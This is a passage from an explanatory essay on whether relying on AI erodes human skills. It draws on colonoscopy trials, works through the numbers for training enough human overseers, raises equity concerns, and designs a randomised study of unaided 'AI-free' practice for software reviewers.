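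The trial found no gain from the software for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so it shows no loss when they work without it. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports that a German randomised trial among experienced doctors in private practice also found no significant improvement in adenoma detection. But *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* reports that at the Japanese centre even doctors with high previous detection rates found more with AI. Detection also rose at the American veterans' facilities that received AI. A hospital should therefore measure whether AI improves detection by its own doctors before assuming that unaided sessions do not lower it.

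Medical bodies disagree about whether colonoscopies should routinely use AI. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) describes three positions from 2025. A BMJ panel weakly recommended against routine use, the European endoscopy society weakly recommended in favour, and an American association made no recommendation. Turning the software off for some sessions would be much harder to justify if all three had strongly recommended using it routinely.

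Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software first to trainees and early-career doctors, because they benefit most. Those doctors also have the most to lose if they never learn to search without it, so the doctors who may most need unaided practice would also lose the most help during it. A clinic might preserve most of the benefit to the patient by showing the software's boxes only to the supervisor. The trainee would search a section of bowel unaided, and the supervisor would then point out anything missed before they moved on. The trainee would get immediate feedback, but a supervisor would have to be in the room and the procedure would take longer.

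### How many trainees does it take?

A profession also has to replace the overseers who leave. Suppose a company needs 100 of them, 8% leave each year and 70% of trainees finish their training. These figures are invented. The company has to replace eight people a year, so it needs:

8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 11.4 trainees

That means taking on 11 or 12 a year. If it took on only nine, about 6.3 would finish, and the number of overseers would slowly fall towards 79, the level at which the 8% who leave each year equal the 6.3 who finish. After ten years it would have about 88, ignoring the delay while trainees qualify. If it stopped training altogether, it would have about 43.

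A company that cuts its trainee intake by a fifth might not notice a shortage for years. If training takes five years, it would then need another five to train replacements. It could hire from competitors, but that wouldn't reduce the shortage across the profession unless some firms trained more people than they needed. Professional bodies or regulators could spread the cost of training, for example by charging every firm that uses AI in place of junior staff and paying the firms that train them.

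If better tools let 50 overseers do the work of 100, a company could manage with about six trainees a year, but it would have to forecast the lower need before cutting its intake.

### Other costs

Working without AI is often slower. In another invented example, if engineers spent a tenth of their time on unaided work and did it at half their usual speed, the company would lose about 5% of its output. In colonoscopy, unaided work may save a little time, because the Norwegian doctors spent longer inspecting the bowel when they had the software. But the records of inspection time left out many procedures.

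Rich institutions can afford more practice without AI than poor ones. A large hospital can have a second doctor watch a trainee, while a small one may have nobody to spare. A student who supports a family may also be unable to take an extra month before a degree. Patients would get different care depending on whether they were booked into a session with AI. A hospital should tell them and let them choose, but if most chose AI, there would be little unaided practice left.

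A month without screens would exclude some disabled students, such as those who read with a screen reader or speak through a device. The organisers should decide which skill they are testing and allow any tool that doesn't perform it. A student could dictate an argument to speech-recognition software without getting help with the reasoning.

An AI-free zone is easier to police when the institution controls the tools. A hospital can switch off its polyp software, but a software company cannot easily stop an engineer from consulting a phone at home. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI against the rules even though they had little to gain, and people would have more reason to cheat if their job depended on the result. A company could supervise a short test once or twice a year and leave ordinary practice ungraded, so that only a few hours need close supervision.

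### A study that would test a zone directly

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They define a "skilling effect" that captures what the colonoscopy researchers were looking for:

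skilling effect = average result of people who have had AI until now and lose it today − average result of people who have never had it

If higher results are better, a negative number means that using AI has made people worse at working without it. To measure this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial with four groups. One has AI throughout, one never has it, one gets it at staggered dates, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. On any given date, researchers can then compare people who have just lost AI with people who never had it. A change in patients or workload would affect both groups, so it would not be mistaken for deskilling, as it might have been in Poland.

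Testing an AI-free zone requires one more group, who use AI for most of their work but have regular unaided sessions. Software reviewers would be good subjects, because a large company has enough of them and can plant faults in a test copy of its code without harming anyone. The company could randomly assign reviewers to three groups for a year:

- AI for all their work
- AI for most of it, with half a day a week of unaided review, after which they learn what they missed
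- No AI for reviewing

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the zone helped. The third group, which could be smaller, would show whether there was any loss for the zone to prevent. The study would need to report results for juniors and experienced reviewers separately, since juniors may still be acquiring the skill that experienced reviewers are only trying to keep.

At the end, everyone would take two tests on unfamiliar code, first looking for faults unaided and then checking an AI's work with their usual tools. In the second test, the researchers would count both the errors participants caught and the correct outputs they wrongly rejected. If the zone improved the first result but not the second, it would have preserved a skill that oversight doesn't use. The company could also track how many reported faults managers fixed in its real products.

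The researchers would need about 63 people in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Testing people at the start would reduce that to about 32 if their scores before and after were strongly correlated (0.7). Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the AI stays the same throughout, which is unrealistic for a software company in 2026. The company could give each new model to every group that uses AI on the same day. That would keep the comparison fair, but the results would describe the year's mixture of models.
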